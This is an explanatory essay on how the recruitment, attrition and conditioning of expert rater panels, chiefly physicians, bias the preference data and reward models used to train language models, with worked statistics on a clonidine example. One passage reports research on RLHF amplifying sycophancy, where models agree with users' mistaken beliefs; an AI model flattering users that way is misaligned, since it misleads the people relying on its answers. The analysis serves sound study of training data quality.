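# Selection and Conditioning Effects in the Expert Panels That Supply AI Feedback Data

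## Expert panels in AI training and the people they might represent

An expert panel in AI development is a group of specialists whom a developer recruits and repeatedly consults to judge a model's outputs or write standards for them. For example, physicians compare medical answers, lawyers grade contract summaries, and programmers review code. Developers use the results to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the opinions of a fairly small group can shape the advice that millions of people receive.

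Pollsters and market researchers have run standing panels for decades and have faced two problems throughout. The people who join a panel may differ from the people it is meant to represent, and membership may itself change how people answer. Panels of physicians who grade chatbots have both problems, and it is also less clear whom they represent. A pollster's panel is meant to represent some population, usually a country's adults, but developers who hire physicians rarely state whom the physicians represent. One can argue that they represent nobody, because their job is to ensure that the medical content is correct.

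### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her 74-year-old father has felt dizzy every morning since he began taking clonidine, a blood-pressure drug, and asks whether he should stop. The model produces two answers. Answer A is four sentences long. It warns that he should not stop on his own because his blood pressure could rebound sharply. It also says he should speak to a doctor today and lists the signs that he needs an ambulance. Answer B is a page long. It gives the same warning, explains why the drug can make people dizzy when they stand up, and describes how to take blood-pressure readings at home. It suggests that he can wait for an appointment later in the week if the readings hold steady and he has not fallen. Neither answer contains a clear factual error. A physician on the panel rates A as better.

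Her mark is one item of preference data, a record of which of two or more answers a rater judged better, or of how the rater scored each. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Raters often mark their choice on a scale of five or eight steps, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Developers commonly reduce this scale to a win or loss before training, so a faint preference counts as much as a strong one.

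In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, raters rank the outputs. Second, where several people judged the same pair, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer fits a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score any given answer. Fourth, the developer fine-tunes the language model, adjusting it so that it more often produces answers the reward model scores highly.

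The third step usually rests on a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, which the developers in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) used for a medical system. The reward model assigns each answer a number $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

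Equal scores give even odds. A has a 73% chance of winning if its score is 1 point higher, and an 88% chance if it is 2 points higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the panel's recorded choices most probable. The developer can then use the model to score answers to questions no physician saw. But which qualities earn a high score depends on what the physicians' choices had in common. A physician who marks answer A may prefer short answers, urgent ones, or ones that send people to a doctor, and the developer can't tell which from the mark alone.

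Rubrics are an attempt to be more explicit. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, that a person or model uses to grade an answer. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods in sequence. Three physicians labeled pairs of model answers to 7,034 real medical questions, one pair per question. A language model, GPT-5.1, received the majority choice for each pair and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that might explain it. One physician then corrected the draft and another audited the corrections, repeating this until both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. In training, the model being tuned wrote eight answers to each question, and a separate judge model checked them against the rubric.

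On the hardest questions of HealthBench, a test built on criteria that physicians wrote, a small open model rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. It reached 21.2% with the machine-drafted rubrics alone, so the physicians' editing added less than two points on these questions and about four on the full test. But the physicians had already influenced the drafts, which GPT-5.1 wrote to fit their preferences. The judge model was another source of discrepancy, since it agreed with the benchmark's own grader on about 88% of individual criteria.

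Someone also has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. One way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divide by the total weight of all the criteria. In the clonidine case, "warns against stopping abruptly" would surely be Essential. Whether "tells him to speak to a doctor today" is Essential or Optional largely determines which of A and B scores higher.

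### Why developers turned to specialists

Much early preference data came from general crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. They can tell whether a reply is polite or answers the question, but few could tell whether a patient can safely stop taking clonidine overnight. *ConRub-Med* (2026) notes that medical answers also need feedback on completeness, safety and the right degree of uncertainty. Matching a reply to a known correct answer does not capture these. Lyu and colleagues consider the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness too coarse for clinical use.

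Long answers create a separate difficulty because a rater can prefer a page of text overall and still miss a dangerous sentence in it. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) addressed this by hiring people with degrees in seven fields to mark the exact phrases that were wrong.

But cost can limit the use of experts. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had run or done this kind of labelling, and all ten said they had to choose between experts, crowdworkers and AI. They regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said that money or time kept them from using experts regularly. Large developers are less constrained. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

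The change improved the medical quality of medical feedback, but it also replaced one group's tastes with another's, which developers seldom discuss. *Whose Gold?* (2026) observes that every preference benchmark depends on a decision about whom to hire, which normally gets a line in an appendix.

### Random samples, volunteers and specialists

Survey researchers distinguish panels by how people join them. In a probability sample, the researcher draws names at random from a list that covers the target population (the people whose judgments the panel should represent), so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes one such panel of roughly 10,000 American adults. People can't volunteer for it. Invitations go to a random sample of home addresses, and the adult in each household with the next birthday takes the survey.

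People join an opt-in panel by finding it through an advertisement or a membership list and signing up, and no one knows what chance any given person had of ending up in it. The polling firm Gallup uses such panels because they are fast and cheap and reach hard-to-find groups, but it warns that a sample can match the population in age, gender and race and still differ in outlook. People who fill in many surveys a month for small rewards may think differently from people of the same demographics who never would. Pew Research Center (2023) compared survey estimates with high-quality government figures on 28 subjects, from voting to health, and found that the average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability-based panels.

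Members of an expert panel are chosen for competence, judged by degree or licence and often by a trial task, but they often come from a pool of volunteers. The specialists in the 2024 error-marking study, three to a field and aged between 22 and 32, came from Prolific, an opt-in platform. Selecting for expertise doesn't require starting with volunteers. Many countries keep a register of licensed doctors, for example, from which a developer could draw names at random.

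The clonidine question can illustrate the remaining survey terms. Suppose the developer writes to 2,000 physicians, 300 sign up, and 120 are still labelling a year later. The missing judgments of the 1,700 who never signed up are nonresponse, and the loss of 180 members is attrition. If the absent physicians would have split between A and B exactly as the remaining 120 do, the developer has lost only some precision. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who enter or stay judge differently from the target population. It would appear here if, say, physicians with free evenings for paid labelling saw fewer emergencies than their colleagues and were therefore less worried about answer B.

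Panel conditioning is a change in a member's judgments, or in how she reports them, caused by her earlier participation. Suppose a physician on the panel has labelled 400 pairs of answers, and a reviewer has twice questioned her choice of an answer without an emergency warning. She now looks for the warning first and picks the answer that has one within seconds. Her labels have changed, though her medical opinion may not have. Or the practice may have improved her judgment, making her a better rater but a less typical physician. Pew Research Center describes the general concern that panelists become more interested in a subject because they are repeatedly asked about it, though it considers the harm to its own surveys slight.

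A professional respondent is someone who takes part in many paid surveys, mainly for the money. Gallup associates professional respondents with rushing, giving the same answer to question after question, and lying on screening questions to qualify for more work. The term fits a physician awkwardly, since the developer is paying for her professional skill. But a physician who works evenings for several data firms has some of the same incentives, and she is the person most likely to be conditioned by the work.

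### Representative of whom

None of these terms means anything until someone has named a target population, because the same panel can represent the medical profession very well and chatbot users very badly. For the clonidine question, there are at least four possible target populations. The panel could represent the model's designers, who may have a policy of sending every worried user to a doctor. It could represent the medical profession, in which case the benchmark is what practising physicians at large would choose. It could represent the users, who in this case are mostly patients and their relatives. Or it could represent the public, including people who never use a chatbot but wait longer in emergency rooms if chatbots send everyone there.

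Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgment. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, so a rater who disagrees with the designers is wrong by definition. Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they did not know, either about the world, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what some community believes or prefers. Under *authority*, raters have standing to decide, and their verdict counts because of who they are, much as a jury's does. Coyne argues that a group of raters can have this standing only if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its verdict.

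| Role of the rater | Who should judge the two clonidine answers | What disagreement among them means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Physicians who choose as the developer would | Somebody misread the developer's wishes |
| Evidence about facts | Physicians who know the drug best | At least one of them is mistaken |
| Evidence about preferences | A cross-section of the people whose preferences the developer wants to know | People differ, and the spread is itself the result |
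| Authority | A random, representative group of the public | A dispute for the group to settle, perhaps by vote |

Coyne finds all three in published work. OpenAI's researchers openly described extension when they wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. They also chose raters using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with themselves. Anthropic's approach that year was closer to evidence, since its researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement.

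Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. If raters are there to reveal community standards, selecting them for agreement with the designers makes no sense, because it removes the people who would have revealed a difference. Coyne also warns of misattribution, where the public description of the process does not match its design. Expert panels seem especially exposed to this. A company might tell the public that "physicians trained this model" while scoring the physicians against its own answer key and dropping those who diverge. It would then be claiming to use the physicians' judgments as evidence while treating the physicians as an extension of its own judgment. The physicians would appear partly responsible for bad answers, even though the company kept control throughout.

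He proposes splitting the judgment into parts and choosing a role for each. The developer should ask people who know whether the model has a medication dose right, because that is a question of fact. Whether the model should sound excited or neutral is largely up to the developer. Offensiveness depends on community standards. On politically contested matters, such as whether a model should take a stance at all, he thinks the public should have binding input. He admits that this leaves open how to weigh the parts when they conflict, and he suggests applying the same three-way test to that question.

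### Do experts need to be representative at all?

For questions with a correct answer, the case against representativeness is very strong. Stopping clonidine suddenly can raise blood pressure, whatever patients believe. If three physicians each judge such a point correctly 90% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 97% of the time. If a representative sample of 101 members of the public judges the same point, and each has only a 45% chance of being right because stopping a pill that makes you dizzy sounds like common sense, their majority is right about 16% of the time, and a bigger sample does worse. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result which shows that adding people helps when each is more likely to be right than wrong and hurts when each is more likely to be wrong. A developer who diluted the physician panel with laypeople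 for the sake of balance would make the model more dangerous.

I see no good reply to that on its own ground.

The arithmetic assumes that the physicians err independently, but people who trained in the same system and follow the same guideline may all make the same mistake. Harvey and colleagues point out more generally that raters can agree with one another while sharing a flawed assumption. The argument therefore shows that the panel need not resemble the public, but not that any small group of physicians is adequate.

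The larger difficulty is that both answers had the facts right, so the physician was choosing between them on length, tone and how much risk they accepted. For the risk, let $p$ be the chance that the dizziness signals something dangerous, $M$ the harm of missing it, and $V$ the burden of a same-day visit that turns out to be unnecessary. Sending the father in today is the better advice when $p \times M$ exceeds $V$, or equivalently when $p$ exceeds $V/M$. If $p$ is 2%, someone who thinks a missed emergency is 100 times worse than a wasted visit has a threshold of 1% and prefers answer A, while someone who thinks it is 20 times worse has a threshold of 5% and prefers B. The physician is the right person to ask about $p$, and she knows a good deal about $M$. But she has no special knowledge of $V$, which depends on how far away the clinic is, who pays, and how much the father dreads going.

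Much of what physicians contribute is judgment of this kind. Lyu and colleagues report that many of the physicians' edits went beyond correcting facts and reflected their emphasis on safety and their preferences about communication. The guidance they distilled with physicians calls for calm, non-alarmist language when danger is possible, and for in-person evaluation as the default when key information is missing. That default is a choice of $V/M$ written into a rubric. All three physicians chose the same answer on 55% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. Some of those splits will come from mistakes or from pairs of about equally good answers. Where they reflect different attitudes to risk, the outcome depends on which physicians the developer hired.

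A defender of experts can answer that caution is part of medical competence. Physicians have seen what happens when people wait, and patients consult them partly for the sense of proportion that experience gives them. This position is reasonable, but it assumes the panel represents the medical profession's sense of proportion, which requires the panel to be a fair sample of the profession.

Food companies have long dealt with a similar problem by having trained assessors describe a product and ordinary consumers say whether they like it. Ares and Varela describe this traditional rule in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*. Companies choose assessors for their sharp senses (about 30% of volunteers fail) and train them in a shared vocabulary. They do not ask the assessors what they like, because the training teaches them to set their own preferences aside and because a panel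 of about ten people cannot represent a market. According to Perfumer & Flavorist (2016), the fragrance company Quest made this a strict rule and added a further reason, that the panel needs one unambiguous task.

Researchers do not always follow the rule that trained assessors describe products and consumers rate liking. *Physicochemical, microbial, and sensory characterization of quinoa-based vegan yogurt* had 12 trained panelists rate "overall acceptability" along with texture and odour, and drew its 80 consumers from the students of a single university. The rule itself has loosened only for consumers. Ares and Varela conclude that consumers can describe products reliably if the method suits them, but still report wide consensus that trained assessors should not rate liking.

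One of their examples also applies to AI training. A trained panel may find two espressos equally bitter because its members have learned to score each element of a flavour separately. Consumers judge the drink as a whole, so a difference in the foam can make one espresso taste far more bitter to them. A physician who scores an answer item by item against a rubric may likewise pass one that makes a frightened daughter more afraid.

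By the standards of food testing, "which answer is better?" is a bad question for a trained panel, because it asks panelists to describe the answers and say which they like in a single mark. Developers often ask it anyway. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that when raters are domain experts, those collecting the data tend to think it is not their place to prescribe criteria, and leave the reward model to learn the criteria from the raters' choices. Developers could instead have physicians check the claim about clonidine and the list of warning signs, and have people like the daughter say whether they understood the answer and would have read to the end.

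However, lay preferences cannot be the final authority in medicine. Ares and Varela cite a study of olive oil in which most consumers' ratings did not match the experts', and in which people liked the oil more when it had rancid and musty notes, which trained tasters consider defects. Liking rancid oil does people little harm, but preferring the more soothing of two medical answers might harm them, which is a reason to let physicians rule out unsafe answers before anyone else chooses among the rest. Even then, the father's same-day visit remains awkward because it requires both the physician's estimate of $p$ and somebody's view of $V/M$, so it is neither a description nor a matter of taste. At present, a developer who asks only physicians gets both from them.

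## How selection and repeated use change what a model learns

Suppose that, in the case of the dizzy father, half of all physicians prefer answer A (see a doctor today) and half prefer answer B (wait if the readings hold steady). Suppose also that 3% of those who prefer A join a developer's panel, compared with 1% of those who prefer B. If there are 100,000 physicians, the panel has 1,500 members who prefer A and 500 who prefer B. It favours A by 75% to 25%, even though every member gave an honest and competent opinion.

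### The selection formula

Survey statisticians have a general formula for this error. Let $y_j$ equal 1 if physician $j$ prefers A and 0 if she prefers B, let $q_j$ be the chance that she joins the panel, and let a bar mark an average over the whole profession. In a large profession the panel's average judgment comes out close to $\overline{qy}/\bar{q}$. Subtracting the profession's own average, $\bar{y}$, leaves the bias:

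$$\text{bias} = \frac{\overline{qy} - \bar{q}\,\bar{y}}{\bar{q}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, y)}{\bar{q}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between preferring A and the chance of joining, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when people who prefer A are more likely to join. Here the average of the product is 1.5% and the product of the averages is 1%, so the covariance is 0.5%. Dividing by the average chance of joining, 2%, gives a bias of 25 percentage points.

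Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI training in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers. If the traits that lead people to take labelling work are correlated with the labels they give, different labellers will produce different labels, and models trained on those labels will differ too.

Only the ratio between the two camps' joining rates matters, so rates of 30% and 10% would produce the same 75% panel as rates of 3% and 1%.

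The chance $q_j$ covers every step between a physician and the data, including some the developer controls. Both camps might apply at the same rate of 4%, but the developer might then score a trial task against an answer key that favours caution. If three quarters of A's supporters and one quarter of B's passed, the chances would again be 3% and 1%, and the developer would have created the bias while believing it was checking competence.

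Selection does much less damage when nearly all physicians agree. If 98% of them believe that stopping clonidine suddenly is dangerous, and those who disagree are three times as likely to join the panel as the rest, 94% of the panel will still be correct.

### Why a bigger panel stays wrong

It's natural to hope that enough data will wash the error out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it usually doesn't. He rewrote the gap between a sample's average and the population's average as a product of three numbers:

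$$\bar{y}_{\text{panel}} - \bar{y} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the profession on the panel, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judgments (0.5 when opinion splits evenly), and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole profession, between being on the panel and preferring A. Meng calls $\rho$ data quality, the square root data quantity, and $\sigma$ problem difficulty. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the developer obtained the sample.

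In the clonidine case, $f$ is 0.02, so the square-root term is 7. An error of 0.25 then requires a correlation of only 0.07, which most researchers would consider negligible.

Meng also estimates the size of the simple random sample that would do equally badly. When opinion splits evenly, it is about $4(f/\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two camps' joining rates. With $f$ and $\Delta$ both at 2%, the panel is about as accurate as four physicians drawn at random. This is true whether the panel has 200 members from a profession of 10,000 or 20,000 members from a profession of a million, because the number of members does not appear in the expression.

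Recruiting more experts doesn't help either if the ratio stays the same. The developer could sign up every supporter of A and a third of B's supporters, which is two thirds of the entire profession, and 75% of the panel would still favour A. Beyond that point, only B's supporters would be left to recruit, so growth would reduce the error. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, similarly concedes that a sample covering 99% of a population will be nearly right even if its collection was somewhat biased.

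Apparent precision does improve with size. The usual 95% margin of error is about 6 points for a panel of 200 and 0.6 points for a panel of 20,000, but both are centered on an estimate of around 75% when the true figure is 50%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For the 2016 American presidential election, he used a large online survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, were about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

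He could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true result. A panel's own data do not show how people who never joined would have answered, and questions about dizziness have no equivalent of an election result to compare against. A developer would therefore have to ask physicians outside the panel, ideally a random sample from a licensing register. Weighting the existing members by age or specialty loses some precision and corrects the bias only to the extent that those traits explain who joined.

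### How much 20,000 labels are worth

So far each physician has given one judgment, but expert panels usually collect many from each member. Labels from the same person resemble one another, so each additional one adds less information about the profession.

Survey researchers met this problem with interviewers, who each influence the answers of everyone they interview. They measure this influence with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which survey guidelines from the University of Michigan define as the variance between interviewers divided by the total variance. In a panel, the experts take the interviewers' place. An ICC of 0 means the experts are interchangeable, while an ICC of 1 means each expert always answers the same way, so 500 labels from one expert are no more informative than a single label. If a panel picks the cautious answer 75% of the time, an ICC of 0.1 means individual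 experts' rates typically differ from that average by about 14 percentage points.

If every expert gives $m$ labels, the variance of the panel's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision. With 40 experts each giving 500 labels and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 499 \times 0.1 = 50.9$, so the 20,000 labels are as precise as about 393 independent judgments.

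In ordinary surveys the variance increases less because $m$ is smaller. *The anchoring method*, a paper on interviewer effects, gives 35 interviews per interviewer and a correlation of 0.03 as typical, which doubles the variance. An expert who labels hundreds of pairs can increase the variance many times over, even if the correlation is equally low.

| Panel | ICC 0.02 | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
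| 40 experts, 500 labels each | 1,821 | 393 | 133 |
| 40 experts, 1,000 labels each | 1,907 | 396 | 133 |
| 400 experts, 50 labels each | 10,101 | 3,390 | 1,274 |

The cells show effective sample sizes. Doubling the number of labels from the same 40 experts adds almost nothing, because the effective size can never exceed the number of experts divided by the ICC, a limit of 400 in the middle column. Spreading the original 20,000 labels over ten times as many experts raises the effective size more than eightfold. By the same rule, if the ICC was 0.1, labels from the three physicians behind ClinAlign could never provide more information about their profession's average taste than 30 independent judgments would, however many pairs they labelled.

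The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among the people who supply preference data. They add that raters who work for the same vendor share instructions, schedules and material, which creates another layer of clustering. In their illustration, 1,000 raters give one label each but work in groups of 200. With a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

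The figure of 393 would be badly misleading if a developer applied it to everything the panel produces. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* stresses that a design effect belongs to a particular estimate made from a particular kind of sample, so a single survey can have many. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a version of the formula that makes the differences visible:

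$$\text{variance inflation} \approx 1 + (m - 1) \times \rho_x \times \rho_u$$

Here $\rho_u$ is the correlation among one rater's unexplained leanings, and $\rho_x$ is the correlation, within one rater's labels, of the factor whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. A rater's specialty doesn't change between labels, so $\rho_x$ is 1 and the full inflation applies to a comparison of cardiologists with family doctors. In their example from economics, a study of earnings with about 387 workers per American state, a correlation of just 0.032 made the correct standard errors for state-level factors 3.7 times as large as the naive ones.

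At the other extreme, some physicians might habitually click the left-hand answer. If the software places A on the left at random, $\rho_x$ is 0, and the habit neither favours A nor inflates the variance through this formula. A physician's taste for caution, however, pushes her towards the cautious answer wherever it appears on the screen. The full design effect therefore applies to the panel's average taste for caution, and to its average tastes for brevity or warmth if experts differ on those.

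Panel selection has almost no effect on what a model learns about facts on which experts hardly differ. The 20,000 pairs may also cover 20,000 different medical questions, and a model can learn from that variety even if the same 40 people supplied all the labels. How well the labels on a single pair represent the profession depends on how many people judged it. Eckman and colleagues put the usual number at around three, which is too few.

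Clustering and selection also need different remedies. In the 40-expert panel, clustering widens the 95% margin from 0.6 to about 4 points, but the estimate stays centred on 75%. Clustering accounts for less than 1% of the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. A developer who hired 400 experts through the same channels would get a much more precise estimate, but selection would bias it just as much.

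### Separating conditioning from attrition

Meng's identity requires that the recorded answers can be trusted, but they may be unreliable even before panelists have served for long. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels record opinions that people made up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. On a standing panel, the work itself may also change people's answers.

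Let $y_{jt}$ be the judgment that physician $j$ would give in month $t$ if she had never worked on the panel. The panel's average in that month is then

$$\bar{y}_{\text{panel},t} = \bar{y}_t + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, y_t)}{\bar{q}} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{recruits}}(s, y_t)}{\bar{s}} + C_t$$

The term $\bar{y}_t$ is the average view of the whole profession in month $t$, and the next term is the selection bias. The attrition term has the same form as the selection bias, except that $s_j$ is the chance that a recruit is still labelling in month $t$ and the averages cover only recruits. $C_t$ is panel conditioning, the average difference between the labels that the remaining recruits give and the labels they would have given without their experience on the panel.

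Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model gives one way to estimate the size of $C_t$. If a share $g$ of the labels comes from raters whose experience has shifted their chance of choosing A by $\delta$, the panel's average moves by $g \times \delta$. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from raters whose chance has shifted by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points. They hypothesize that raters worn down by distressing material might come to prefer emotionally validating answers. They say they have no direct evidence of this in preference labelling, but the arithmetic applies to any kind of conditioning.

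A developer who sees only the panel's totals can't tell whether attrition or conditioning changed them. For example, a panel might start with 200 physicians, of whom 150 prefer A and 50 prefer B. A year later 100 remain and 80 of them prefer A, so A's share has risen from 75% to 80%. Attrition alone could explain this if nobody changed their mind but 80 of A's supporters stayed and only 20 of B's did, perhaps because B's supporters got tired of reviewers querying their choices. Conditioning alone could also explain it if half of each group left for unrelated reasons, leaving 75 and 25, and the reviewers' comments then persuaded five of the 25 to prefer A.

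Individual records help somewhat, because they show whether anyone switched. If they show five switches, all from B to A, the panel work may have caused them. But a new guideline may have changed opinion across the profession, in which case the panel's shift reflects that real change.

Selective leaving can also produce the same records. Over the year, ten of the original 200 physicians might have switched from B to A and ten from A to B, with no influence from the panel. If all ten who moved to B then quit, while five of the ten who moved to A stayed, the remaining physicians' files would show five switches to A and none to B. The panel never collected the missing evidence, which is how the physicians who quit would have answered after leaving.

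Statisticians make the same distinction. According to *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025), estimates can still be unbiased if dropping out depends only on answers people gave in earlier rounds. Bias arises when it depends on the answer they would have given in the round they missed. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) adds that analysts cannot tell from the collected data alone how much damage attrition has done. Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I use a Panel?*, tried to separate attrition bias from conditioning bias without assuming anything beyond the design of the sample, and could only estimate a range for each. A developer who wants a more precise estimate needs data from outside the series, such as labels from new recruits on the same items.

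Checking inter-rater agreement won't reveal the problem. Two physicians drawn at random from the evenly divided profession agree on the clonidine pair 50% of the time. Two members of the 75% panel agree 62.5% of the time, and after the panel drifts to 80%, they agree 68% of the time. A manager who tracked only agreement would conclude that quality was rising.

### From the panel to the model

Suppose the developer trains on the original panel, the one that favours A by 75% to 25%. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward gap gives the logarithm of those odds:

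$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

A fair sample of the profession would have produced a gap of $\ln 1$, which is 0. The whole reward gap is selection bias.

The developer then tunes the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from the model it started with. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, taken over the answers the tuned model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. Tuning looks for the answer probabilities that maximise

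$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the known exact solution to this problem. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With only two answers this becomes

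$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability and $\pi$ the tuned model's. If the two answers start out equally likely, the first ratio is 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the second factor is $e^{2 \ln 3} = 9$. The tuned model gives answer A nine times as often as B, or 90% of the time.

One can check that 90% is the best compromise by setting B's score to 0 and A's to 1.10. A model that gave A 75% of the time would get a reward of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.07, for a net of 0.76. Always giving A would bring a reward of 1.10 and a penalty of 0.35, for a net of 0.75. At 90%, the net is 0.80.

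So an even split in the profession has become 75% in the panel and 90% in the model. The increase from 75% to 90% depends heavily on $\beta$. Xiao and colleagues show that with equally likely starting answers and $\beta = 1$, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split, here 75%. At $\beta = 2$ it would give A about 63% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. With no penalty, the model would give the majority's answer every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

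Majority voting before training exaggerates the panel's preference further. If three members of the 75% panel judge a pair independently, the majority prefers A 84% of the time. A reward model fitted to those verdicts has a reward gap of 1.69, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the tuned model gives A 97% of the time.

Small shifts grow in the same way. If conditioning moves an evenly split panel by 3 points, to 53%, the reward gap is 0.12, and a model tuned at $\beta = 0.5$ gives A 56% of the time. That difference may not matter for one question about clonidine, but a reward model applies what it has learned to questions no physician has judged, so a slight advantage for cautious answers could also make advice on chest pain and children's fevers more cautious.

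An experiment on a different bias, models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, gives this mechanism some support. For each question, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on the questions where the reward favoured it, and less on the rest. The researchers did not recruit a biased panel and follow its bias through training, so the size of the effect for expert panels is unknown.

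### What would make the error smaller

The 90% figure depends on several idealised assumptions. One is that the reward model matches the panel's proportions exactly, which in practice takes many labels on the same or similar pairs. Another is that tuning reaches the true optimum. Developers often stop early, and a model that began at 50% would then probably end up below 90%. Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions in their proofs and warn that finite data and limited models could change the predicted amplification.

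The least realistic assumption here is that the model starts with equal odds of giving A or B. If it starts by giving A 20% of the time, the same training raises that to 69%, but if it starts at 1%, training raises it to only 8%. Shapira and colleagues find more generally that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is already confident of one kind of answer. Real models are often this confident, at least about exact wordings. When Xiao and colleagues drew two random answers from the same model, its preference for one over the other was usually close to 0% or 100%, possibly because the probability of any exact text falls steeply with its length. A and B are therefore better read as two kinds of answer, "go today" and "wait and measure", each with many possible wordings.

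Reward scores depend on log-odds, which give lopsided results more weight, so a kind of answer can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average score. Suppose a standard "go today" answer beats nine out of ten "wait" answers by 60% to 40%, but loses to the tenth, an exceptionally good one, by 99% to 1%. It wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its score is slightly below the average for the "wait" answers. A few outstanding answers of the less favored kind can therefore offset a panel's mild bias.

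A developer can also remove the amplification directly. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards variety in the answers. Under this penalty, the ideal tuned model reproduces the reward model's proportions whatever the starting point. In their experiments, a practical version brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to those proportions than standard training did. If the method worked perfectly on the clonidine panel, it would lower the model's figure from 90% to 75%. Lowering it further to 50% would still require physicians who never joined the panel.

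## What AI developers and data firms disclose about their panels

A physician's chance of ending up in a developer's data, the $q$ of the selection formula, is the product of her chances of hearing of the work, applying, passing the screening and staying. After that, her influence depends on how many tasks she completes. Developers and the data firms they hire could count people at each step but publish few of the counts, so most of what outsiders know comes from appendices to research papers, company announcements and journalists' interviews with workers.

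### InstructGPT's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. The contractors were generalists, and OpenAI usually told them to skip any task they lacked the expertise for.

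OpenAI screened candidates for its labeling team in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both sets of choices with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but said it could not legally hire by demographic criteria. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on the first two tasks and a score of 6 on the third, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. Ouyang and colleagues mention an "initial pool" of candidates but don't give its size, so people outside OpenAI cannot calculate what share passed.

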